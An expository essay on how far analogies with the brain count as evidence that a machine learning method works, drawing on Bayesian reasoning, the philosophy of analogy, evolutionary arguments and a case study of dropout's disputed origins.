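# How much evidence a brain analogy gives for a machine learning method

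## What people claim when they say a method is inspired by the brain

A brain-inspired justification is a claim that a machine learning method should work, or does work, because the brain does something similar. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Appeals to the brain go back to the field's beginnings. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate, and in the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine based on that model. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex later influenced the networks that made computers good at recognising images. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) cite this history in *NeuroAI and Beyond* to support their view that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". Researchers recommend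 newer methods on similar grounds, for instance by saying that a network should replay its past experience because brains do. How much such an argument should raise confidence in a method depends on exactly what the person is claiming.

### Artificial neural networks and real neurons

Most of the methods in question concern artificial neural networks, which the writer Wright (2026) describes as "modeled loosely on the human brain". A network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum:

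y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset, and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Engineers arrange the units in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Without f, the layers would only multiply and add, and any number of them would be equivalent to a single layer.

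Training finds good values for the weights, which usually start out random. The training program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss L. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would change L. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Developers often split training into stages. Pretraining is a first stage that comes before training on the task or data of interest.

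A network with many weights can overfit, which means it fits its training examples almost perfectly, including their accidental details, but does badly on new examples. Engineers detect overfitting by keeping some examples out of training and comparing the error on them with the error on the training examples. Techniques that reduce overfitting are called regularisation.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives rewards (such as points in a video game) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It has no right answers to compare its actions with. An agent can lose a game because of a move it made a hundred steps earlier, so much of the difficulty is working out which actions led to a good or bad result.

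A unit resembles a neuron only about as far as the weighted sum in the formula. Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that even very active neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second, and that typical rates in the cortex may be below one per second. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, can be so unreliable that only one message in ten gets across. Brains also make heavy use of loops, whereas large language models pass information forward through their layers. Animals are born with many of their skills or the means to acquire them quickly, so they do not learn from scratch. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for some 5,700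 years.

Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, adds differences in wiring and learning. A biological neuron generally either excites the cells it connects to or inhibits them, a rule called Dale's principle, and the inhibitory cells alone come in hundreds of subtypes. An artificial unit can have positive and negative outgoing weights at once. Backpropagation is also a poor description of how the brain learns, because it sends error signals backwards through an exact copy of the forward weights, and biologists have found no such symmetry in the brain. These differences are not necessarily flaws to fix. Etter also reports that networks built to obey Dale's principle can train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals in a standard range, so in that case moving closer to the brain neither improved nor reduced training efficiency.

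### Four meanings of "brain-inspired"

Nobody copies the brain in full, so a method with this label shares some features with the brain and lacks many others. The label itself can stand for four different claims:

- an account of where the idea came from, which is a matter of history;
- a reason to try the idea, meaning a ground for spending effort on a test, which need not make success likely;
- a reason to expect success, which is a claim about probabilities before anyone has run the test;
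- an explanation, offered once the method is known to work, of why it works.

A hypothetical method, blink training, shows how one of these claims can be true when another is false. An engineer is training a network to recognise actions in video, and a faulty camera driver turns one frame in fifty black. The network does better on new videos than an earlier one trained on intact footage, so the engineer keeps the fault as a feature. The idea for the method did not come from the brain.

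A speech recognition researcher remembers that people blink many times a minute without noticing the gaps, and decides to replace short stretches of her recordings with silence. The test takes an afternoon, so it is worth running even if she thinks it has a one in twenty chance of success. It would be a mistake to raise that estimate to four in five because of blinking, which is very little evidence that the method will work. People blink mainly to keep the surface of the eye moist, and a visual system that copes with gaps does not necessarily benefit from them.

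The engineer publishes the method and writes that black frames force the network to carry information across a gap, as the visual system does during a blink. This explanation may be correct even though blinking played no role in the invention. It may also be wrong, since the black frames may only teach the network to rely less on overall brightness. In that case, varying the brightness of whole clips, without any gaps, would bring the same gain. If the engineer had got the idea from a textbook on the eye, it would be true that the eye inspired the method, but the explanation would be just as doubtful.

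Real claims often shift from one meaning to another within a page. The 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues traces past advances to neuroscience, then lists three weaknesses of current AI (dealing with the physical world, learning flexibly, and using energy and data economically) and describes them as problems that brains evolved to solve. It moves from describing where ideas came from to suggesting that ideas from the brain will succeed. A list of past successes supports that expectation only if brain-derived ideas have succeeded more often than ideas from elsewhere, and checking this requires counting the failures too.

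Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, combined two of the meanings in an interview with Clark (2017), *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*. His main reason for looking at the brain was that "it's the thing that works", the only thing known to have general-purpose intelligence, which is a reason to try ideas taken from it. His second reason was the track record of those ideas. He said AI researchers had laughed at people who took ideas from the brain, telling them that nobody studies a bumblebee to design a 747, but the ideas had turned out to be extremely relevant. A track record can be a reason to expect success if it is fair.

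### The argument from the only working example

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives the fullest version of the case. They argue that the space of possible designs for a machine with human-level general intelligence is vast and that probably very few of them would work. A random search would almost certainly fail, so any information about where to look is valuable. The human brain, in their words, is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible", so they think it makes sense to study how it works, along with animal minds, which share parts of the same machinery.

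Hassabis and colleagues see two benefits in studying the brain. The first is inspiration for new algorithms and architectures. If neuroscientists found that an unfamiliar kind of computation was critical to a mental function, it would be an excellent candidate for building into an artificial system. The second is validation of existing techniques. If a known algorithm is later found in the brain, they regard this as strong support for its plausibility as a component of general intelligence. They therefore expect that extra engineering effort on an algorithm that performs below expectations is likely to be worthwhile if neuroscientists observe that the algorithm is core to the brain's functioning.

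Validation requires more trust than inspiration. Inspiration only has to provide a reason to test an idea, while validation implies that a research manager should expect a currently disappointing algorithm to succeed eventually. *AI and Neuroscience*, a shorter piece for general readers by Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, describes validation more cautiously, as a sign that an approach "may be on the right track".

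They also limit what they want to borrow. Biological plausibility is "a guide, not a strict requirement", since for an engineer what works is all that matters in the end. And they borrow only at certain levels of description, using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the goal of a system (the computational level), the procedure that achieves the goal (the algorithmic level) and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementation level). Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, illustrates the distinction. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The procedure keeps a prediction V(s) of the future reward to expect from each situation s, and corrects it after every step by an amount proportional to

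δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a number, usually slightly below one, that discounts later rewards. If things go better than predicted, δ is positive and the prediction rises. The machinery might be a computer chip or, as recordings from dopamine cells suggest, an animal's midbrain.

Hassabis and colleagues want the brain's goals and procedures and regard its machinery as less relevant. This separates their programme from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail, and from neuromorphic computing, which builds hardware that works more like nerve tissue. It also lets an engineer set aside many of the gross differences between networks and brains as differences in machinery. But an engineer has to know what a feature of the brain is for before deciding which of these levels it belongs to, and neuroscientists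 often haven't found that out yet. Hinton told Clark, for example, that nobody really knows why neurons spike. One theory is that the spikes supply useful noise that prevents overfitting, and another is that they encode numbers in their timing. Either theory would make spiking part of the procedure, but if both are false it could be a quirk of the hardware.

Hassabis and colleagues use "neuroscience" broadly, to include psychology and the study of behaviour. A method can therefore count as neuroscience-inspired even if its inventors had in mind conditioning experiments on animals rather than any finding about neurons. Hassabis and colleagues also concede that neuroscience has rarely given engineers complete solutions to re-implement, and has more often raised useful questions and provided first leads.

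Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, restated the premise more cautiously, saying that the brain may not be the upper limit of intelligence but is the only example that everyone accepts. The premise is weaker than it was in 2017 because language models now pass professional examinations and solve open problems in mathematics. They give designers another working example to learn from, even if people disagree about how general their intelligence is. The premise also never established which features of the brain matter. Brains show that a design with all their features works, but not whether any one of those features would help a network that lacks the rest.

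Other researchers claim more or less for neuroscience than Hassabis and colleagues do. Zador and colleagues (2022) call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI and argue for large investments in it. Hinton has changed his mind since the interview with Clark. According to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*, he said in a 2024 lecture in Dublin, "I stopped believing that if you make them more like brains, they'll get better." The psychologist Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, goes further and argues that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run against general methods that exploit growing computing power.

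### Four questions for each case

General positions like these are hard to test, but claims about individual methods are easier. Four questions show which meaning of "brain-inspired" applies to a particular method.

1. Did the brain finding come before the method? Dated papers and inventors' own accounts can settle this. If the likeness was noticed only once the method was known to work, it is an after-the-fact analogy. It may still be a case of convergence, in which engineers and evolution arrived separately at a similar solution.

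2. Did the finding settle a design choice? Gershman warns that inspiration is always loose, because no one can transfer every detail, and that the notion is then in danger of becoming vacuous. "The brain is noisy" is compatible with hundreds of different algorithms. A finding does real work when the designers would have built something else without it.

3. Did that choice cause the gain? A method can have a brain-inspired part and owe its success to some other part. Researchers check with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The best comparison is a matched control, a system of equal size, with the same data and computation, that lacks the brain-inspired feature. For blink training, an informative comparison would be an otherwise identical network that saw clips of varying brightness and no black frames.

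4. Does the gain hold in today's systems? Many methods proved themselves on networks that were tiny by current standards, with little data. A technique that prevents overfitting on a few thousand images may do nothing for a model that sees most of its training text only once.

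## How a brain analogy could count as evidence that a method works

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. A brain analogy therefore supports a method only if people can find such analogies more easily for methods that work than for methods that fail. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for updating beliefs on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much support the analogy gives.

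### Bayes' rule and the brain story

In its odds form, as set out in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the theorem multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it:

P(W)/P(F) × P(E | W)/P(E | F) = P(W | E)/P(F | E)

W means that the method works, i.e. that it beats a matched control, and F means that it doesn't. E is the evidence, and P(E | W) is the probability of seeing E if the method works. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds that the method works.

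Take some invented numbers. Suppose 10% of new methods work, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a researcher who goes looking for a likeness to the brain finds one for 90% of the methods that work and for 70% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 7. The brain story has moved the probability of success from 10% to 12.5%. Counting methods gives the same result:

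| What the researcher has, out of 1,000 methods | Methods that work (100) | Methods that fail (900) | Chance that such a method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain story | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| No brain story | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |
| A specific prediction, made in advance and met | 50 | 90 | about 36% |

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that a likelihood ratio can often be bounded even when the separate probabilities are vague. If 70% of failed methods have a brain analogy, the ratio is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, even if every successful method has one too. An analogy could then raise a 10% probability of success to at most 13.7%. How strongly a brain analogy supports a method depends mostly on how easily people can produce one for a method that fails.

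Brain analogies seem easy to find, even for opposite methods. Gershman lists four purposes that researchers have proposed for the randomness of neural activity: escaping from poor solutions, sampling from probability distributions, exploring new actions and regularisation. An engineer can therefore cite this randomness to support four different kinds of method. Young brains also grow a surplus of synapses and later prune many of them, so an engineer can cite the brain for adding connections during training or for removing them.

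The last row of the table describes a different sort of evidence. Blink training, the imaginary method from earlier, blacks out some video frames. Suppose a researcher reasons from blinking that black gaps about as long as a blink will help a network, while the same number of black frames scattered one at a time will not. She writes this down, runs a small pilot experiment and finds that pattern. If half of the methods that work would pass such a test, and only a tenth of those that don't work, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Most of this evidence comes from the pilot experiment. The brain analogy contributed a specific result to look for that people would have had little other reason to expect.

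Treating an analogy as evidence is awkward because the facts it cites are usually already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), information that is already part of someone's background knowledge cannot raise a probability by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies help earlier, when people decide which hypotheses deserve a serious prior probability. An analogy can be counted either as evidence or in the prior, but not in both. If the 10% came from the success rate of brain-inspired methods, it already accounts for the likeness to the brain, and multiplying by 1.3 would count that likeness twice.

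### What makes an argument from analogy a good one

In an argument from analogy, someone uses what is known about one system (the source) to draw a conclusion about another (the target). The two share some features and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. Nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones. Counting similarities fails because many of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. Philosophers have instead tried to describe what connects the shared features to the inferred one.

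The convolutional network, which long dominated computer vision, is a useful test of their proposals. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights, so a detector for vertical edges is the same at every position. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version, the neocognitron of 1980, on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The analogical argument would be that cats recognise things with cells that each respond to a small region of the view, so a network with similar units should recognise things too.

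Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science* shaped the modern debate, set three requirements for an argument by analogy. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. And the target must not lack anything essential to that connection. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats her example of someone who wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, but being spherical does not make a planet habitable. The Earth also has an atmosphere, which people need, and the moon has none, so the argument fails however many irrelevant likenesses its defender adds.

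The cat and the network meet the requirement of observable likeness, since both have units that respond to small regions of the visual input. The causal requirement is harder to meet. Damage to the visual cortex impairs sight, so the cortex as a whole matters, but a recording from one cell shows only what that cell responds to, not what the animal would lose if its cells were arranged differently.

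Differences between the two systems are a bigger problem for the argument. Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradict the assumption that the units are copies of each other. In their 1959 study, the regions that cells responded to varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. A later study found that these regions grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Yet using identical copies mattered greatly in practice, because it sharply reduced the number of weights a network had to learn. An engineer who thought the variation between cells was essential to vision would have had to reject the argument, and would have missed a design that worked.

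Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's requirements with two broader conditions, which he restates in *Norton’s material theory of analogy* (2020). The first, prior association, requires the person making the argument to spell out how the shared features lead to the inferred one in the source. This link can be causal, a mathematical proof or a statistical regularity. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that no known difference between the source and the target prevents the same link from holding in the target. Bartha imagines an advocate who has to satisfy a polite but moderately sceptical critic.

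For the convolutional network, the advocate might propose that the link is that cells detecting simple shapes at many positions allow later stages to recognise an object wherever it appears. The critic can then identify which differences between cats and computers matter to this link. The network's lack of spikes doesn't matter, but the link may not hold for a different task. In a spreadsheet with ages in one column and incomes in the next, a pattern means something different in each position, and a detector that treats all positions alike will confuse those meanings. The analogy is therefore reasonable for photographs but poor for spreadsheets, even though the network resembles the cat's brain equally closely in both cases.

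The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the search for general conditions is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each analogical inference depends on a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain peaks catching the sun, as happens on Earth at dawn. This inference works because shadows form the same way in both places. The Earth was just a convenient illustration of that fact, and Norton remarks that Galileo could as well have thought of a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

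In computer vision, the equivalent fact is that an edge or a corner looks much the same wherever it falls in an image. Anyone who knows this can argue for using identical detectors across the image without citing research on cats. The fact also suggests an experiment in which an engineer scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, so that neighbouring pixels no longer come from the same part of the original image. The advantage of the design should then disappear.

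Norton's view matches how engineers treat analogies they rely on. In fluid mechanics, the Reynolds analogy links a fluid's friction against a pipe to the heat it passes to the pipe's wall. Its modern form is the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Engineers took measurements to learn how far they could trust the analogy, and found that it is a rough approximation for turbulent gases and fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow of any kind. In machine learning, the counterpart to these measurements is an ablation.

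Bartha replies that Norton's account covers only some good analogies. Often the shared fact is what researchers are trying to discover, so it can't justify their first guess. This is the usual situation with the brain. Engineers turn to neuroscience because nobody knows what makes a network succeed. If they knew the relevant fact, the brain would be as dispensable as the Earth was in Galileo's argument. The two philosophers are closer on this point than they look. Knowing why a feature helps the brain makes the argument stronger but less dependent on the brain. Engineers therefore need the analogy most when they don't know why the feature helps, which is also when the analogy is weakest.

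### The argument from evolution

People who cannot explain why a feature helps the brain may still trust it because evolution produced it. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. Evolution optimised the brain, so its features are there because they make it work well.
2. Evolution optimised it for tasks similar to the engineer's.
3. Evolution worked under constraints similar to the engineer's.

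If all three hold, a feature of the brain will probably improve an artificial network. This would explain why methods that work are more likely to have a brain analogy than methods that don't, and it would make the likelihood ratio well above 1.

The premise about optimisation is more likely to hold for the brain as a whole than for any one part. Natural selection modifies what ancestors already had, and some features are side effects or leftovers. It also favours survival and reproduction, which may lead to a different design from the one that eventually performs best. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares two imaginary species that reach the same level of performance as adults. One has 98% of that performance at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month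 and its generations are shorter. The month would matter little to an engineer, who can train one network and copy its weights to any number of others.

The premise about tasks holds better for some methods than for others. Zador describes an animal's tasks as the "four Fs": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. Finding food and avoiding predators require vision and movement, so the premise is reasonable for a robot that has to cross a room. It is much weaker for a program that predicts protein structures or writes software, because no animal's ancestors had to do either. Humans use language, but a language model learns from written text, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain around it.

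The premise about constraints covers several quite different limits on the brain.

An animal has to find food to power its brain, which favours neurons that stay silent most of the time. A company can buy more electricity if a heavier computation gives better answers. Gershman notes that chips which imitate the random spiking of neurons use far less energy, but that AI developers have mostly preferred other designs as more convenient and effective. When Harvard set up its Kempner Institute, he suggested that an institute serious about brain-inspired AI should limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb. The directors did not take up the idea. Power is scarce in a hearing aid or a small drone, as it is in an animal, so the analogy gives more evidence for methods meant for those devices.

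A synapse can change only in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and the chemicals around it. Backpropagation doesn't have this limit, because the computer running it can access every weight in the network. A learning rule that works well within the brain's limits may therefore be a poor replacement for backpropagation on a computer.

A fully connected network of N neurons has about N² connection strengths, so a million neurons would need about a trillion. The human genome has about three billion letters. Real brains are much more sparsely connected, but they also have billions of neurons, and Zador concludes that the genome can hold only compressed rules for wiring them, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. Engineers don't face this limit, because they can store a trained network's weights and copy them exactly. A repetitive pattern of wiring in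 the brain may therefore exist because it is easy to encode in genes. Zador suggests, more hopefully, that the compression acts as a form of regularisation and that imitating it could lead to networks that learn quickly. If so, the limit itself would be worth copying, and engineers can test this by imposing it on a network.

Even a very active neuron sends only about 50 spikes in half a second, so brains have to do a great deal in parallel to react in time. Processors take billions of steps a second, and they can also carry out operations that would be awkward for neurons. For example, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, depend on multiplying one set of unit activities by another. Transformers also take in a whole passage at once, whereas a listener hears the sounds of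 speech one after another. Evolution may never have had the chance to use a feature that the brain lacks, so its absence is little evidence against it.

Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to collect as many. Zador thinks children can learn from far fewer examples mostly because animals begin life with much of what they need, rather than because children have a better learning algorithm that engineers should copy. Spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born, colts walk within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. If he is right, evolution has already provided much of what a network must learn in training, so an engineer who copies only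 how animals learn during their lives leaves out the part that makes fast learning possible.

Some arguments from evolution still hold despite these mismatches, because some problems have so few good solutions that the constraints hardly matter. Fish and submarines are both streamlined because water resists anything that moves through it. The same can happen with learning. An animal and a game-playing program both receive rewards long after the actions that earned them, and both can benefit from correcting their predictions along the way. Temporal-difference learning does this, and researchers had worked it out by the 1980s, before recordings linked it to dopamine cells in the 1990s.

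Gershman considers such convergence a more plausible guide than inspiration, though a weaker one. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, he takes this as "a pretty good clue" that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He adds that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and that it is most useful when performance tests cannot separate the candidates. He thinks the structure of the problem will always constrain algorithms more strongly than the brain does. The reply from shared problems therefore works best when someone can say what the problem is and why it leaves few options, as they can for streamlining but not for fish scales.

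### Choosing which details to copy

Gershman thinks nobody can decide which details of the brain to transfer to machine learning without already having a computational theory. Neuroscientists, for example, took information theory from engineering and used it to interpret the firing of neurons. An engineer who looks to the brain for support is also likely to start from a theory she already has, and to notice the details that fit a method she already favours.

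Such selection weakens the evidence even if every likeness she reports is real. Suppose that any one feature of the brain resembles a successful method 10% of the time and an unsuccessful one 5% of the time. For a feature chosen in advance, a match has a likelihood ratio of 2. If she instead looks through n features and reports the best match, and matches are independent, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single feature. With 20 features, she will find a match for 88% of the methods that work and 64% of those that fail, a ratio of about 1.4. With 50 features, the figures are 99% and 92%, and the ratio is below 1.1.

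A reader who sees only the reported match cannot tell which of these ratios applies, because that depends on the size of the search. A fair comparison would include the size of the search, which authors seldom describe. It would also include the features of the brain that the method contradicts, which they seldom list. Fukushima's design, for example, contradicted the variation between cells.

### Why predictions count for more than later fits

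The *Prediction versus Accommodation* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, lists the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person lists all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both lists match the same 99 results and predict heads on toss 100, but the second person's prediction is far more believable. The probability of guessing 99 tosses by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, less than one in a billion billion billion, so the second person is much more likely to have some reliable way of predicting the coin.

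Philosophers would say that the second person predicted the results and the first accommodated them. A neuroscientist who used the brain to predict correctly which of many untried network designs would succeed would be like the second person. Her success would be evidence that the brain is a reliable guide, and her next prediction would deserve more trust. Someone who explains why the winning design resembles the brain only after the results are known gives no such evidence.

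John Maynard Keynes denied that the order of events matters, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent ground for it, and that any extra support comes from that ground. A lucky guess gains nothing from being made in advance. On this view, an after-the-fact analogy could be as good as a prediction if the knowledge of the brain behind it was as specific and relevant.

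That condition is hard to check, so it helps to know the order of events. Peter Lipton, another philosopher, argued that people who already know the answer tend to fudge a theory to fit it, without noticing how forced the theory has become. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compare the danger to overfitting. A theory built around known data may fit accidental features of those data, as an overfitted network does, whereas a theory that predicts new data cannot have been fitted to the accidental features of the new data.

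Deborah Mayo emphasizes severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. A claim can pass a severe test even if someone built it from the data. For example, a teacher who calculates a class's average exam score bases the claim on the scores, but the scores would not fit the claim if it were false. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A search for similarities between a network and the brain is much more like the infant study than the class average.

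John Worrall argues that an accommodated result can support a specific claim within a theory without supporting the theory itself. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports a particular wavelength for anyone who already accepts the wave theory, but it is not evidence for the theory.

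The claim that the brain uses noise leaves even more open, including how much noise a network needs, in which layers, and at what stage of training. If engineers find these settings by trial and error, their success supports the settings but gives hardly any evidence that the brain was a good place to look for a method, because they could have tuned a method from any other source in the same way.

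It is often unclear from historical records whether a finding guided a method or was linked to it later. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, suggests presuming in such cases that the fit was an accommodation and judging its strength on that basis, since an accommodation is still some evidence.

### When a weak analogy is still a good reason to try

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed objects attracted the electrical fluid, and he proposed an experiment to find out whether they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve shared properties and attraction to points.

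According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy can get an idea through a first screening without establishing how probable the idea is. Passing that screening is enough to give researchers a reason to try a method.

Whether a test is worth running depends on the stakes as well as the probability of success, p. If the test takes c days and a success would save V days, running it saves time on average when pV is greater than c. For a method that would save a company 100 days of work, a one-day test is justified at any probability above 1%, and a 50-day test at any probability above 50%. The brain story in the table, which raises the probability from 10% to 12.5%, changes neither decision. It matters only when the break-even probability is between 10% and 12.5%, or when someone has to choose which methods to test first.

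A laboratory with time to test 20 of the 1,000 methods would expect two successes if it chose at random, and 2.5 if it chose only methods with a brain analogy. The extra half a success is a real benefit if collecting the analogies takes no work. If the laboratory chose methods that had already passed a test of a specific prediction in a pilot experiment, it would expect about seven successes, but it would also have to run the pilots.

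Failed tests can also remove the reason an analogy gave for trying an idea. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and spent years searching the light that atoms emit for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually explained that light in a completely different way. Suppose a method with a brain analogy has a 12.5% probability of working and is given a full test that 80% of working methods and 10% of the others would pass. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, and its probability of working drops to about 3%.

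## Dropout and its several origin stories

Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of a neural network's units each time the network processes a training example. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* and set records with it in speech and image recognition. Its inventors and later writers have traced it to sexual reproduction, unreliable neurons and the staffing of a bank.

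### How dropout works

Suppose a network has four hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Each sends its activity, multiplied by its outgoing weight, to a single output unit that adds up what it receives.

| Hidden unit | Activity | Weight | Full contribution | Coin toss | Contribution in training | Contribution at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | keep | 2 | 1 |
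| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | drop | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −3 | drop | 0 | −1.5 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | keep | 2 | 1 |
| Output | | | 3 | | 4 | 1.5 |

For each training example, the program tosses a fair coin for every hidden unit to produce a random mask, a list of which units to keep. Here B and C drop out and the output is 4. Backpropagation then corrects the weights of the remaining units, and the program draws a new mask for the next example.

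After training, the program uses all the units. Twice as many are now active as in a typical training step, so it halves their outgoing weights. The output becomes 1.5, which is also the average output over all 16 masks. Many programs now rescale during training instead. They double the contributions of the surviving units, which gives an output of 8 for the mask in the table, and leave the weights unchanged at test time. The output at test time is then 3, again the average over all masks.

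Suppose the right answer in the example is 1.5. The finished network gets it right, but only because C's large negative contribution offsets the positive ones from the other three. Hinton and colleagues call this kind of dependence co-adaptation. The masks repeatedly disrupt it during training. If C alone drops out, the output is 6, and if only C remains, it is −3. The squared error, averaged over the 16 masks, is 5.25. If each unit had a full contribution of 0.75, the finished network would still output 1.5, but the average squared error in training would be about 0.56. Training therefore favours units that are useful in many combinations.

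### The 2012 experiments

Hinton and colleagues usually dropped half of the hidden units in one or more layers, and in some experiments they also dropped 20% of the inputs. They tested the method on handwritten digits, recorded speech, photographs and news stories. For the digits, the table gives the number of mistakes on 10,000 test images.

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Other differences |
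|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no pretraining | 160 | about 130, or about 110 with some pixels dropped too | The 160 is the best earlier published result; the new networks also had a limit on the size of their weights |
| Digits, pretrained deep belief network | 118 | 92 | Same pretrained network |
| Digits, pretrained deep Boltzmann machine, five runs | 88 to 103 | 77 to 83 | Same pretraining |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% | Different learning rate |
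| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% | Extra layer with dropout |
| Large photographs (ImageNet, 2010 version) | 48.6% | 42.4% | Two extra layers with dropout |
| News stories (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% | Same layers |

The drop in error of more than six percentage points on ImageNet is the most striking result but not the cleanest test of dropout, because the network with dropout also had two more layers of 4,096 units each. According to Hinton and colleagues, these layers improved the results with dropout but made them worse without it, because the network overfitted badly. For the speech and photograph tasks, they also chose the network design that did best with dropout on a separate set of examples, which may have put the networks without dropout at a disadvantage.

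The pretrained digit networks are a better test. In the five Boltzmann machine runs, the worst result with dropout was better than the best result without it. Together with the Reuters result, which came from networks with the same layers, this is good evidence that randomly omitting units reduced errors on the networks and datasets of the time. Dropout also made training slower, taking about four days on ImageNet instead of two.

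### Sex, spikes and bank tellers

The 2012 paper ends by comparing dropout to evolution rather than the brain. Hinton and colleagues saw an "intriguing similarity" between dropout and a theory of sex that the biologist Adi Livnat and others had published a few years earlier. On one reading of the theory, it is useful that sexual reproduction splits up sets of genes that work well together, even though this looks wasteful. A function is more likely to survive a change in the environment if several small sets of genes can each perform it, perhaps less well, than if it needs one large co-adapted set. Hinton and colleagues compared reliance on a large co-adapted set to overfitting.

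Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave the same theory a more prominent place in *Dropout*, opening the "Motivation" section with it and calling it "a motivation for dropout". Two years earlier, a paper had ended by noting the theory's similarity to dropout. Either account could be honest, because people can have an idea for several reasons and write down only some of them at first.

Hassabis and colleagues gave a different origin for dropout in their 2017 case for neuroscience-inspired AI. Citing the 2012 paper, they wrote that dropout was motivated by the randomness of biological systems, which contain "neurons that fire with Poisson-like statistics", meaning that their spikes occur roughly independently at random times. But the 2012 paper doesn't mention neurons firing at random. The only biological analogy it gives for dropout is sex, although it does compare other parts of its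 networks to the brain. In an appendix, it compares units that pool the activity of their neighbours to complex cells in the visual cortex, and it describes another part of the networks as a form of the inhibition found between real neurons.

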